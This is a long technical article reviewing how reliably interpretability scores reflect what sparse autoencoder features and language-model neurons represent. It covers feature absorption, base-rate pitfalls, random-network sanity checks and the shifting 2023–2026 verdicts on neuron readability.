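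Autointerpretation scores can fail to show that an SAE's features would still change with more training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a strict match in the large-data SAE rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Autointerpretation scores did not rise steadily with more data, and in several settings they were higher with less.

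### What happens when one word changes?

Even within one SAE, small changes to a text can alter which features fire. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, 66% to 73% of the most active features stayed the same, depending on the model and SAE. Changes designed to disrupt the SAE had much larger effects.

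Some turnover is reasonable, since a feature for a particular word should switch off when that word is removed. The researchers also tracked a few features for each text, those with the highest or lowest activations, and none of them switched on or off after a synonym replacement. So the features that changed were probably the weaker ones. Monitoring one strongly active feature may therefore be fairly safe from ordinary rewording, but a list of every feature active in a text is less reliable.

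Larger changes cause more trouble. Tian and colleagues tested features on new texts resembling their activating examples. Human raters, who did not know which texts were which, judged 79% of the texts on which features failed to fire to be indistinguishable from the activating examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. So most of the failures came from the features, not from badly written texts. Across 2,061 features, the correlation between autointerpretation scores and how reliably the features fired on new texts was only 0.24.

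## How can the chosen examples make a feature look clearer than it is?

Tian and colleagues found these failures only because they tested features on new texts. A judge normally sees a few dozen passages from one text collection, often those on which the feature fires most strongly. These passages may share a topic even if the feature responds to other things elsewhere, and they don't show where the feature should have fired but didn't.

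### One neuron, three meanings

The classic demonstration, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), examined neurons rather than SAE features. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences came from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of text from Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT turns each sentence into 768 numbers, which the researchers treated as the activations of 768 neurons.

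The sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the Quora set were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had looked at only one of these collections would have written a clear description of the neuron that didn't fit the other two.

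To find out how common this was, the researchers judged sets of ten sentences for patterns. Some sets contained the ten sentences that most activated a randomly chosen neuron. Others contained the top ten for a random direction, which mixes all 768 numbers in random proportions, and the rest contained ten random sentences. Two people judged each set, knowing which collection the sentences came from but not how they had been chosen. A pattern could be any property that at least three of the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length.

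| Source of the ten sentences | Number judged | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Annotators rarely found a pattern in random sentences, so they weren't just imagining patterns. But they found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons, so a pattern is weak evidence that a neuron is a meaningful part of the model. The patterns also changed with the text, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The sample was small: the counts for the separate collections add up to 25, so there may have been fewer than 25 different neurons.

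Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the sentence collections, which occupy different regions of BERT's internal space. A simple classifier could identify with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the most extreme sentences in any direction often come from one cluster and share its topic. Similarly, the ten northernmost towns in Italy are mostly German-speaking and Alpine, and those in Australia are tropical, but these shared traits don't define "north".

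The annotators also contributed to the illusion. One found an average of 0.56 patterns per set, and another found 1.6. A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly. On the Quora questions, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others accounted for 48% of all top activations, but the illusion persisted when the researchers removed those sentences.

Some meanings did hold across collections. For each neuron and each of 915 common words, the researchers checked whether the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across five levels of activation. In any single collection, 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four collections, but almost none would have by chance.

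The experiment is now mostly of historical interest, since it covered neurons in one small model. When Templeton and colleagues compared random samples of neurons and SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet, the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts, and the features were significantly more specific. But SAE features still have the problem to some extent. Van der Ben and colleagues' explainer gave one SAE feature different descriptions on general text and on code, and scores also change across text collections. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tested five features from a single SAE with coffee-related descriptions. All five fired on phrases from all five categories, and none fired clearly more on the phrases its own description covered.

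### What weaker activations look like

Even within one collection, the strongest examples are a small and unusual sample. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that more than 98% of a feature's activations fall below the top level, and that these look much noisier.

Templeton and colleagues tested whether a feature's description fits its weak activations as well as its strong ones. They took about 1,000 activations of each of four features and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text fit the description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations all fit well, but the fit got worse as the activations weakened. They chose these four features because they were easy to interpret, so a typical feature may fit its description less well.

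The weaker activations were often related to the description in some way. A feature for transit infrastructure fired strongly on trains, tunnels and bridges, and weakly on mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that something is present, or how central an example is. Weak activations could also be SAE errors or interference from features with overlapping directions. Or the description may be slightly wrong in a way that only shows when the feature is weakly active.

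Researchers who rely on the strongest examples argue that strong activations affect the model most. This is close to a mathematical fact for the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, because a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation. They acknowledge that there is no conclusive argument for larger models. Templeton and colleagues add that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse.

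But weak activations can still make up most of a feature's total activation. If 98% of a feature's firings are weak, and these are on average a tenth as strong as the rest, they supply 83% of the total (9.8 units for every 2 from the strong firings). This doesn't happen with every feature. Most of the Arabic-script feature's total activation came from text in Arabic script, even though the feature often fired on other text when it was barely active.

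One compromise is to count every activation but give stronger ones more weight. Anthropic's researchers describe such a score in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's series of interpretability papers and notes. The score suits someone who wants to know what a feature does when it has a large effect. It is less suitable for someone who wants the feature to trigger an alarm at any activation above zero, because most alarms would come from weak activations. A dispute about whether neurons are readable is also about how much weak activations should count.

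### Text on which the feature stays silent

Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity, meaning how reliably a feature fires on text it should detect. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activate it, ten of them from the strongest activations. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten similar texts, and the sensitivity score was the share of these on which the feature fired. They deliberately gave the model no description of the feature. When they had tried including automated descriptions, the new texts activated the features less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

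Most features did well, with average sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with about a million. Only about 6% of the features with high autointerpretation scores fired on half or fewer of their new texts, so the figures don't support Parkhamchuk and Payne's citation of the study as showing that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity. Still, chance is unlikely to explain those failures. A feature that really fires on 90% of such texts would fire on five or fewer out of ten only about once in 600 tests, so we would expect about two such cases among the 1,347 high-scoring features, but there were 82.

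Results are much worse when the test texts only have to match the name that researchers gave the feature. In *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering* (2024), a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Turner, Jermyn and Batson had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of ordinary text and rate how relevant each was to the concepts behind the same four features from Claude 3 Sonnet. They found enough relevant snippets to test three of the features. These features mostly did not fire on the relevant snippets, even though a feature counted as firing if it was active anywhere in a snippet's 128 tokens. The "brain sciences" feature did not fire on a passage about nerve growth in the central nervous system, and the "popular tourist attractions" feature did not fire on one about Angkor Wat.

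The two studies are compatible because they test different things. Tian and colleagues tested whether a feature fires on close relatives of its own examples, while Turner and colleagues tested whether it covers everything its name suggests. A feature can pass the first test and fail the second if its name is too broad. Other features often fire where the named one doesn't. For example, one fires close to the word "brain" in contexts where the brain-sciences feature often doesn't fire. But Turner and colleagues couldn't account for all the relevant snippets even with groups of features. Their test is more relevant for anyone who wants to search text for a concept.

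### How features learn to skip cases

What Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption causes some gaps in sensitivity. It happens when one property always comes with another. For example, "short" starts with S, but the letter-S feature does not fire on it.

The penalty in SAE training explains why. Suppose that the model represents "starts with S" by a direction $p$ and "short" by a direction $c$, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. On the word "short", the SAE must reconstruct $p + c$. It can do this with two features, each with an activation of 1, or with one feature that combines both directions:

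$$p + c = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the activations add up to 2 in the first case and $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, in the second, so training favours the combined feature. The S feature then has to stay off for "short", because otherwise the SAE would add the S direction twice. It still fires normally on other words.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small artificial setting with four known properties. When the properties occurred independently, the SAE learned one clean feature for each. When they changed the data so that the second property occurred only with the first, the feature for the first stopped firing whenever the second was present.

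They also checked that the same thing had happened with "short" in Gemma-2-2B. The "short" feature's direction aligns with "starts with S" only about a fifth as closely as the main S feature's direction does, but the "short" feature activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Removing the "short" feature badly hurt the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When they first took the S component out of the feature, removing the rest had no significant effect.

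Even ten newly written texts might not reveal the problem, unless one of them happened to contain "short". Chanin and colleagues could find the gap because they had a list of words with known first letters and a probe that could read the letter from the model's activations. They defined the absorption rate as

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{words on which another feature has taken over}}{\text{words that the probe classifies correctly}}$$

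They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Rates were higher in SAEs with more features and in those with fewer features active at once. The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts a word only if the main features are completely inactive and a single other feature has clearly taken over their role.

A related effect, feature splitting, is less harmful than absorption. One SAE had one feature for words beginning with a capital "L" and another for words beginning with a lowercase "L". Each is easy to recognise, and a researcher can combine them. Absorption is harder to repair because the exceptions are arbitrary and hidden in features that seem to be about something else.

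New training methods aim to prevent absorption. *C²R* attributes absorption to a penalty applied to each input separately, so nothing encourages the SAE to use the same feature every time a property appears. The paper adds a term that rewards consistency across inputs. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) instead disrupts which words occur together during training. Both papers report less absorption. According to *HiPACE* (2026), Matryoshka SAEs did best on SAEBench, a set of standard tests that includes absorption, when a moderate number of features was active. But Tian and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs, like the other designs they tested, became less sensitive as their dictionaries grew.

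### When 95% accuracy means one in 500

The mix of passages in a test can mislead as much as the passages themselves. Suppose half the passages in a test activate a feature, and a description of the feature predicts which ones do with 95% accuracy, accepting 95% of the activating passages and rejecting 95% of the others. In ordinary text, however, the feature fires on only one passage in 10,000.

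In a million ordinary passages, 100 activate the feature, and the description picks out 95 of them. It also wrongly picks out 5% of the other 999,900, which is 49,995 passages. The share of its picks that activate the feature is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 49{,}995} \approx 0.0019$$

or about one in 500. The description is still informative, since a passage it picks is 19 times as likely to activate the feature as a random one. But someone who used it to predict where the feature fires would almost always be wrong.

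A description with a balanced accuracy of 95% can be nearly useless or excellent, depending on which mistakes it makes. If it matches every activating passage and 10% of the others, only one in 1,000 of the passages it matches activates the feature. If it matches 90% of the activating passages and none of the others, every passage it matches activates the feature.

Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness when they simulated features of different frequencies. For features that fire on more than 10% of inputs, nearly every measure scored an exact description higher than one that was too broad. For rarer features, the difference in scores shrank towards zero on several measures, including balanced accuracy. If a description of our one-in-10,000 feature covers all its passages and an equal number of other passages, half of its picks are wrong, but its balanced accuracy is 0.99995. F1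 and correlation don't have this problem if researchers calculate them on a representative sample.

Such a sample has to be very large. If a description matches none of 100 random non-activating passages, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean more than 300 wrong picks for every right one. To be 95% confident that about half of the picks are right, a researcher would need roughly 30,000 non-activating passages with no false alarms. At the price Paulo and colleagues estimated for detection, testing that many would cost about $1.80 per feature, or $176,000 for 100,000 features.

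### What better examples cost

Looking for mistakes where they are likely takes fewer tests. A few near-miss negatives, passages that resemble the activating ones but should not activate the feature, can show that a description is too broad. Templeton and colleagues did this by hand for a feature that fired when a Python program contained the misspelled variable "rihgt". The feature also fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages, so it wasn't specific to Python. It did not fire on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero, so it wasn't limited to typos in code. They concluded that it represents many kinds of errors in code, though not necessarily all of them.

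Writing near-miss tests takes time and a good guess about where the feature's boundary lies. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent automated the work. For a feature about recorded evidence, for example, it wrote sentences about music videos to check whether the word "video" was enough to activate the feature. A full investigation cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. Investigating the roughly 12 million active features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost about $5 million to $20 million at that rate. Near-miss tests also make the score harder to interpret, because a description that fails on rare, difficult cases may still work well on ordinary text.

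Sampling across the whole range of activations takes little extra computing, since the software has already recorded them. The main drawback is a loss of clarity. The explainer may miss the pattern, as it did with the feature about food, and a description that covers weak activations may be too complicated for the scorer to apply. Human raters also have to be paid, which is why *Beyond Top Activations* puts so much effort into choosing the images.

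Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several text collections. Four collections take about four times as much scoring as one, and a feature may rarely fire in some of them. If a description fails on a new collection, the researcher also has to find out whether it was wrong or only incomplete.

Tian and colleagues' method generates new texts for each feature with a single request to a language model. But it covers only features that activate on at least 15 passages in two million tokens of text, and that still activate when the software shortens those passages to a few words on either side. The features that pass these filters tend to be common and simple. The language model also may not write about a concept in all the ways that people do. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests on generated inputs favour overly narrow descriptions, because researchers know which inputs they asked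 for but not which of the other inputs also contain the concept.

Turner and colleagues avoided that bias by filtering real text, but they needed 160,000 ratings per concept, and the method still failed for the Golden Gate Bridge feature because the bridge came up too rarely. A feature that fires on one passage in 10,000 would fire about 16 times in a sample of that size.

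## Do the scores tell a trained network from a random one?

Researchers often treat a high interpretability score as evidence about what a network has learned. A sanity check tests this by removing what the network learned, for example by replacing its weights (the numbers adjusted during training) with random ones. If the researchers are right, the score should fall. If it stays high, it may still be accurate, but it measures something that is also present in an untrained network.

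In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran such a test on methods that highlight the parts of an image that matter to a network's decision. When they randomised the network's weights, the maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but those from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM hardly did. The maps that hardly changed resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no network.

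### Transformers with random weights

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a version of their one-layer model with random weights. The SAE still found many features that responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". It also found features that the researchers couldn't interpret, which fired on seemingly arbitrary pieces of text such as code. They concluded that training gives a model richer structure than the text alone supplies. But they judged the features by eye, so they did not test whether an automatic score would show the difference.

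Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made that test. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. The researchers took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random numbers in place of all its weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
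- the same, but with the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that stand for tokens at the model's input, and the matching weights at its output
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control with trained weights, in which every token enters as a fresh list of random numbers, so that the same word is different each time it appears.

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested descriptions of 100 features. On both fuzzing and detection, the trained and random models had similar scores across model sizes and layers, and both models' scores were far from the control's. Several control features shown in the paper scored between 0.46 and 0.57 on fuzzing, where 0.5 is chance. Sixteen randomly chosen features from the largest trained model scored between 0.63 and 0.99.

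Noise is unlikely to explain the similarity, even though van der Ben and colleagues found that fuzzing ranks individual features unreliably. The scores of those 16 features have a standard deviation of about 0.11, so averaging over 100 features should be enough to detect a gap of about 0.03 between two SAEs.

Some badly designed SAEs also got autointerpretation scores similar to those of standard ones. On a model with a billion weights, SAEs with a very small dictionary and only four active features did so despite reconstructing the activations clearly worse. Cutting the SAE's training from a billion tokens to a million did lower the scores, mainly in later layers.

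### Why a random network has features that are easy to describe

An SAE can learn a feature for a word even when the model's weights are random. The word "small" enters the model as the same list of numbers each time it appears in the text, and the fixed random weights turn it into a similar pattern each time. The control removes this regularity, and its scores drop to about chance.

A little algebra shows how structure can survive. Suppose that the input is a mixture $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists which few properties are present and $D$ holds a direction for each. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

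$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but $z$ is the same, so the output is still a mixture of the same few properties. Real networks also contain steps other than matrix multiplication. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks could also add apparent structure. When the inputs were pure noise, SAEs could still rebuild the networks' outputs from relatively few features. They leave open whether preserving structure or adding it matters more in language models.

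The features that survive are also the easiest kind to describe. The paper shows the strongest examples for nine features from random models, and each feature fires on the same token in all of its examples. One fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", which have nothing in common except those letters. A description such as "the token 'Stark'" would be correct and would probably score very well, but it wouldn't describe learned computation, because the network hasn't learned anything.

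Trained models have single-token features too, but they also have others. To measure the difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If $p_v$ is the share of its total activation that falls on token $v$, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

The entropy is 0 for a feature that fires on one token and about 1.39 for a feature that divides its activation equally among four. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, while in random models it tended to stay low. In the largest model, features of the random versions generally scored worse the more tokens they covered, but some features of the trained version covered many tokens and still scored well, a difference that average scores hide. One such feature, in a late layer, fires on the beginnings of surnames like "Dunham" and "Jolie" and scored 0.90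 on fuzzing.

### Random parts in the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model trained and randomised part of the SAE. The researchers built three baselines:

- Frozen Decoder: the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder: the directions start random and can move only a limited distance, staying within a cosine of 0.8 of where they began. The encoder learns.
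- Frozen Encoder: the patterns that trigger the features are random. Only the thresholds for firing and the decoder learn.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on four kinds of test. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. Probing measures how accurately a probe can detect a concept, such as a profession, from one feature or from five, where 0.5 is chance. Editing swaps feature activations between inputs such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak in Paris. The table gives results for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

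| | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The fourth test was detection, with GPT-4o-mini as the scorer and 50 activating and 50 random passages per feature. The score averaged 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one widely used SAE five times and estimated that a similar test can't reliably detect differences below about 0.016, so the gap of about 0.02 here is close to that limit.

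Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current tests can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The second conclusion is sound, but "match" is too strong. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each test, which was the Frozen Decoder for probing (0.69) and the Soft-Frozen Decoder for editing (0.73). Neither baseline did well on both. Across two models, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, even with only three runs of each.

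The editing scores make the versions look more alike than they are. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. One baseline on Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and its probes did no better than chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. In a later layer of Gemma, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, probably because none of the edits worked. The Frozen Decoder's 0.55 in the table is therefore only slightly better than the score for doing nothing.

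The Soft-Frozen Decoder is the strongest baseline, but it is also the least random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true direction has practically no chance of lying within reach of any of the 73,728 starting directions. A feature can still move a long way toward it. If $r$ is the starting direction and $f$ is a true direction perpendicular to it, the limit allows

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

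which has a cosine of 0.6 with $f$. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the baseline leaves room for a good deal of learning. Tighter limits reduced its scores only a little, however. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, probing with one feature fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

The Frozen Encoder is the most relevant baseline for autointerpretation. The score depends on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, and the other two baselines let their encoders learn freely. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. In the fully trained SAE, at least two-thirds must have, since the average could not otherwise be 0.90. The score therefore responds to learning in the SAE, but almost a third of random patterns still pass as interpretable, much as random directions in BERT did for Bolukbasi and colleagues.

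### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each SAE the right dictionary size and number of active features. They counted a known feature as found if some SAE feature had a similar direction.

When all the true features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features (one found 3 out of 3,200). The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times as common as others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common.

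Reconstruction is thus a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right features. But the 7% to 9% figure sounds worse than it is, because the most common 9% of the features account for about 59% of all firings in this set-up. The artificial data are also unusually crowded, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, compared with 160 in 2,304 for the main tests on Gemma. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen baselines were again competitive.

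Chanin used artificial data to check several other tests of SAE quality against known features, but could not check autointerpretation this way because artificial features are only lists of numbers, which give a language model nothing to describe.

### Replies and other measures

The first version of the paper by Heap and colleagues had a bolder title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and it prompted a debate among interpretability researchers. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant blamed the evaluation methods and expected features from random networks to be much worse. Another pointed out that the random features in the paper's appendix were all single-token ones, and that a feature for a token's position in the text would not appear in a random network. The later version of the paper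 largely agrees, saying that SAEs may well capture more from trained models and that the problem is relying on average scores.

Some other measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. *SAEBench* (2025), which introduced a widely used set of tests, reports that SAEs from a trained model did significantly better than those from a random one on most tests that use labeled concepts. Part of the gap comes from the models themselves, since probes trained directly on the activations, without an SAE, reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one. Klotz and colleagues' image-editing test also distinguishes trained SAEs from random ones.

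A measure can pass one sanity check and fail another. One of the *SAEBench* tests trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, then removes the SAE features linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. This test was among the best at separating trained models from random ones. But when Chanin ran it on SAEs at different stages of training, removing 500 features at a time, the scores fell as training went on, so an untrained SAE would have scored higher than a trained one.

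The result of a sanity check also depends on which examples are tested. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the saliency test with images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided Backprop had failed the original test but passed this one. Similarly, a test limited to features that no single word can explain might separate trained language models from random ones even if fuzzing on a random sample of features does not.

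### What to compare a score with

A score needs a comparison that removes the thing it is supposed to be evidence for, and that depends on the claim.

| Claim | Comparison |
|---|---|
| The description fits this feature | Other features' descriptions, tested on the same passages |
| Training the SAE produced the feature | Features from an SAE with a random, frozen encoder on the same model |
| Training the model produced the feature | Features from an SAE trained on the same model with random weights |
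| The feature responds to more than one word | A rule that names only the feature's most common token |

Everything else should stay the same, including the passages, the explainer and the scorer. Korznikov and colleagues also recommend repeating the training several times and reading the gap on each measure separately, rather than giving a single pass or fail.

Such comparisons also show how strongly a single feature's score indicates that the encoder was trained. In their Gemma test, scores above 0.7 were two to just over three times as common with a trained encoder as with a random one. If a researcher initially thought a feature was equally likely to come from either encoder, a score above 0.7 should raise the probability that it came from the trained one from 50% to between 69% and 77%.

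## Why were neurons judged unreadable in 2023 and readable in 2026?

Unlike sanity checks, which change the network and keep the judge fixed, research on neurons between 2023 and 2026 mostly changed the judge. In 2023, two research teams found almost no readable neurons in the language models they studied. In 2026, other teams found that most neurons in newer models were readable. These teams also used different tools and evidence, and a different definition of what it means for a neuron to have one meaning.

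### Two verdicts, three years apart

At Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues' rater gave the median neuron 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Anthropic wrote in *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary for general readers, that most of the properties it had found with an SAE can't be seen by looking at neurons one at a time. At OpenAI, Bills and colleagues found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, or roughly 5,200, interpretable by their most generous measure. That was about five times as many as reached a simulation score of 0.8, so the count already depended heavily on the measure.

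In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project and now works at the startup Goodfire, published the opposite view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

A pole is one side of a neuron, positive or negative. Many recent models use gated neurons, whose activation is a product of two parts:

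$$a = \text{SiLU}(g) \times u, \qquad \text{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

Both $g$ and $u$ are weighted sums of the neuron's inputs. When $g$ is large and positive, the gate is open and $a$ takes the sign of $u$. When $g$ is very negative, the gate is closed and $a$ is usually close to 0. A gated neuron can therefore be strongly positive on some text and strongly negative on other text, whereas the neurons that researchers judged in 2023 could, in effect, only be strongly positive.

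Counting poles instead of neurons raises the score. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still be unrelated.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed in November with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested them in three ways:

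- A judge model used the description to tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- The researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.
- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

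Later that month, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reported work from a research programme at Anthropic. It examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

These results don't share a scale, as the table shows.

| Study | What it counts | What the judge looks at | Result |
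|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Neurons | Examples from the whole activation range | Median of 0 out of 14 |
| Bills and colleagues | Neurons | How well a description predicts activations | About 1.7% interpretable |
| Cammarata | Poles | How many jobs the activations suggest | About 90% have one main job |
| Tigges and colleagues | Neurons | Predictions from a description | 95% accuracy against random text |
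| Shone and Dunlap | Cases in which a neuron contributes to the output | What the neuron adds | Two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer |

Several things changed at once, so the difference between 1.7% and 90% can't be treated as a measure of progress. The evidence that each change mattered varies in quality.

### How much did the models change?

Cammarata's best evidence that the network affects whether neurons are readable comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. He and the other researchers who first studied it found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He has since retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, but with the same size and training data, and judges 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer to be easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. A single neuron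 in a smaller version might respond to many kinds of car, while larger versions have separate neurons for specific kinds.

The comparison controls for size and data but not for who judges the neurons. The person who now judges them clear is also the one arguing that they are. Cammarata himself partly blames weak tools for how unreadable the neurons seemed in 2023.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect neurons to be less crowded than researchers once thought. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to pack extra properties into the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, because the need for compression is greater there. She doesn't expect them to do the same in neurons, because packing everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, researchers might still need SAEs for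 the stream even if they can read neurons directly. But an uncrowded neuron can still have two unrelated meanings, and training favoured such a neuron in Bricken and colleagues' example with four situations.

Newer models can't be the whole explanation. Claude 3 Sonnet is far larger and newer than GPT-2 XL, but the neurons that Templeton and colleagues examined in it still looked polysemantic.

The most famous polysemantic neuron, in InceptionV1, has been reinterpreted without being changed. It responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. This can be tested, because a V shape that belongs to neither a cat nor a car should also activate the neuron. More generally, researchers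 could separate the effect of the models from that of the judges by running the 2026 tools on GPT-2 XL's neurons.

In mixture-of-experts models, a neuron in an expert group receives only the tokens that the model sends to that group. The LessWrong forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that such neurons look unusually selective only on those tokens. In two models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method instead made the neurons look almost as selective, so the sorting accounted for much of their apparent cleanness. inneratom-ai has not yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of group depends much less on the token. Cammarata reports that models with and without expert groups look roughly similar.

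### Better explainers and more attempts

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the non-profit lab Transluce, showed how much the explainer matters. It described both poles of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It followed the OpenAI pipeline but had the explainer write 25 descriptions for each pole, varying the examples it saw, and kept the description with the best simulation score.

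One neuron in their paper responds to fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". Five attempts at describing it gave these scores:

| Description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Official documents or technical information | 0.01 |
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Certain capital letters, such as "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |

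A researcher drawing one of these five at random would have had an 80% chance of concluding that the neuron was hard to read. Some neurons may have failed in 2023 for this reason. Choi and colleagues found that the best score rose with the number of attempts, following an almost perfect power law, so a neuron's measured readability depends partly on how much someone is willing to spend. Their method cost about $0.046 per neuron, or $21,000 for the whole model.

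On a sample of neurons that the researchers had also described by hand, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human descriptions scored 0.55. The score is a correlation on 20 top-activating passages and five random ones, not the percentage of neurons that are interpretable. With that mix of passages, a description can be too broad without losing many points. Choi and colleagues had also trained a new simulator on this model's neurons, which may have raised scores beyond what the better descriptions alone would have. Puri and colleagues found that many neurons in the same model had descriptions with high simulation scores but low purity.

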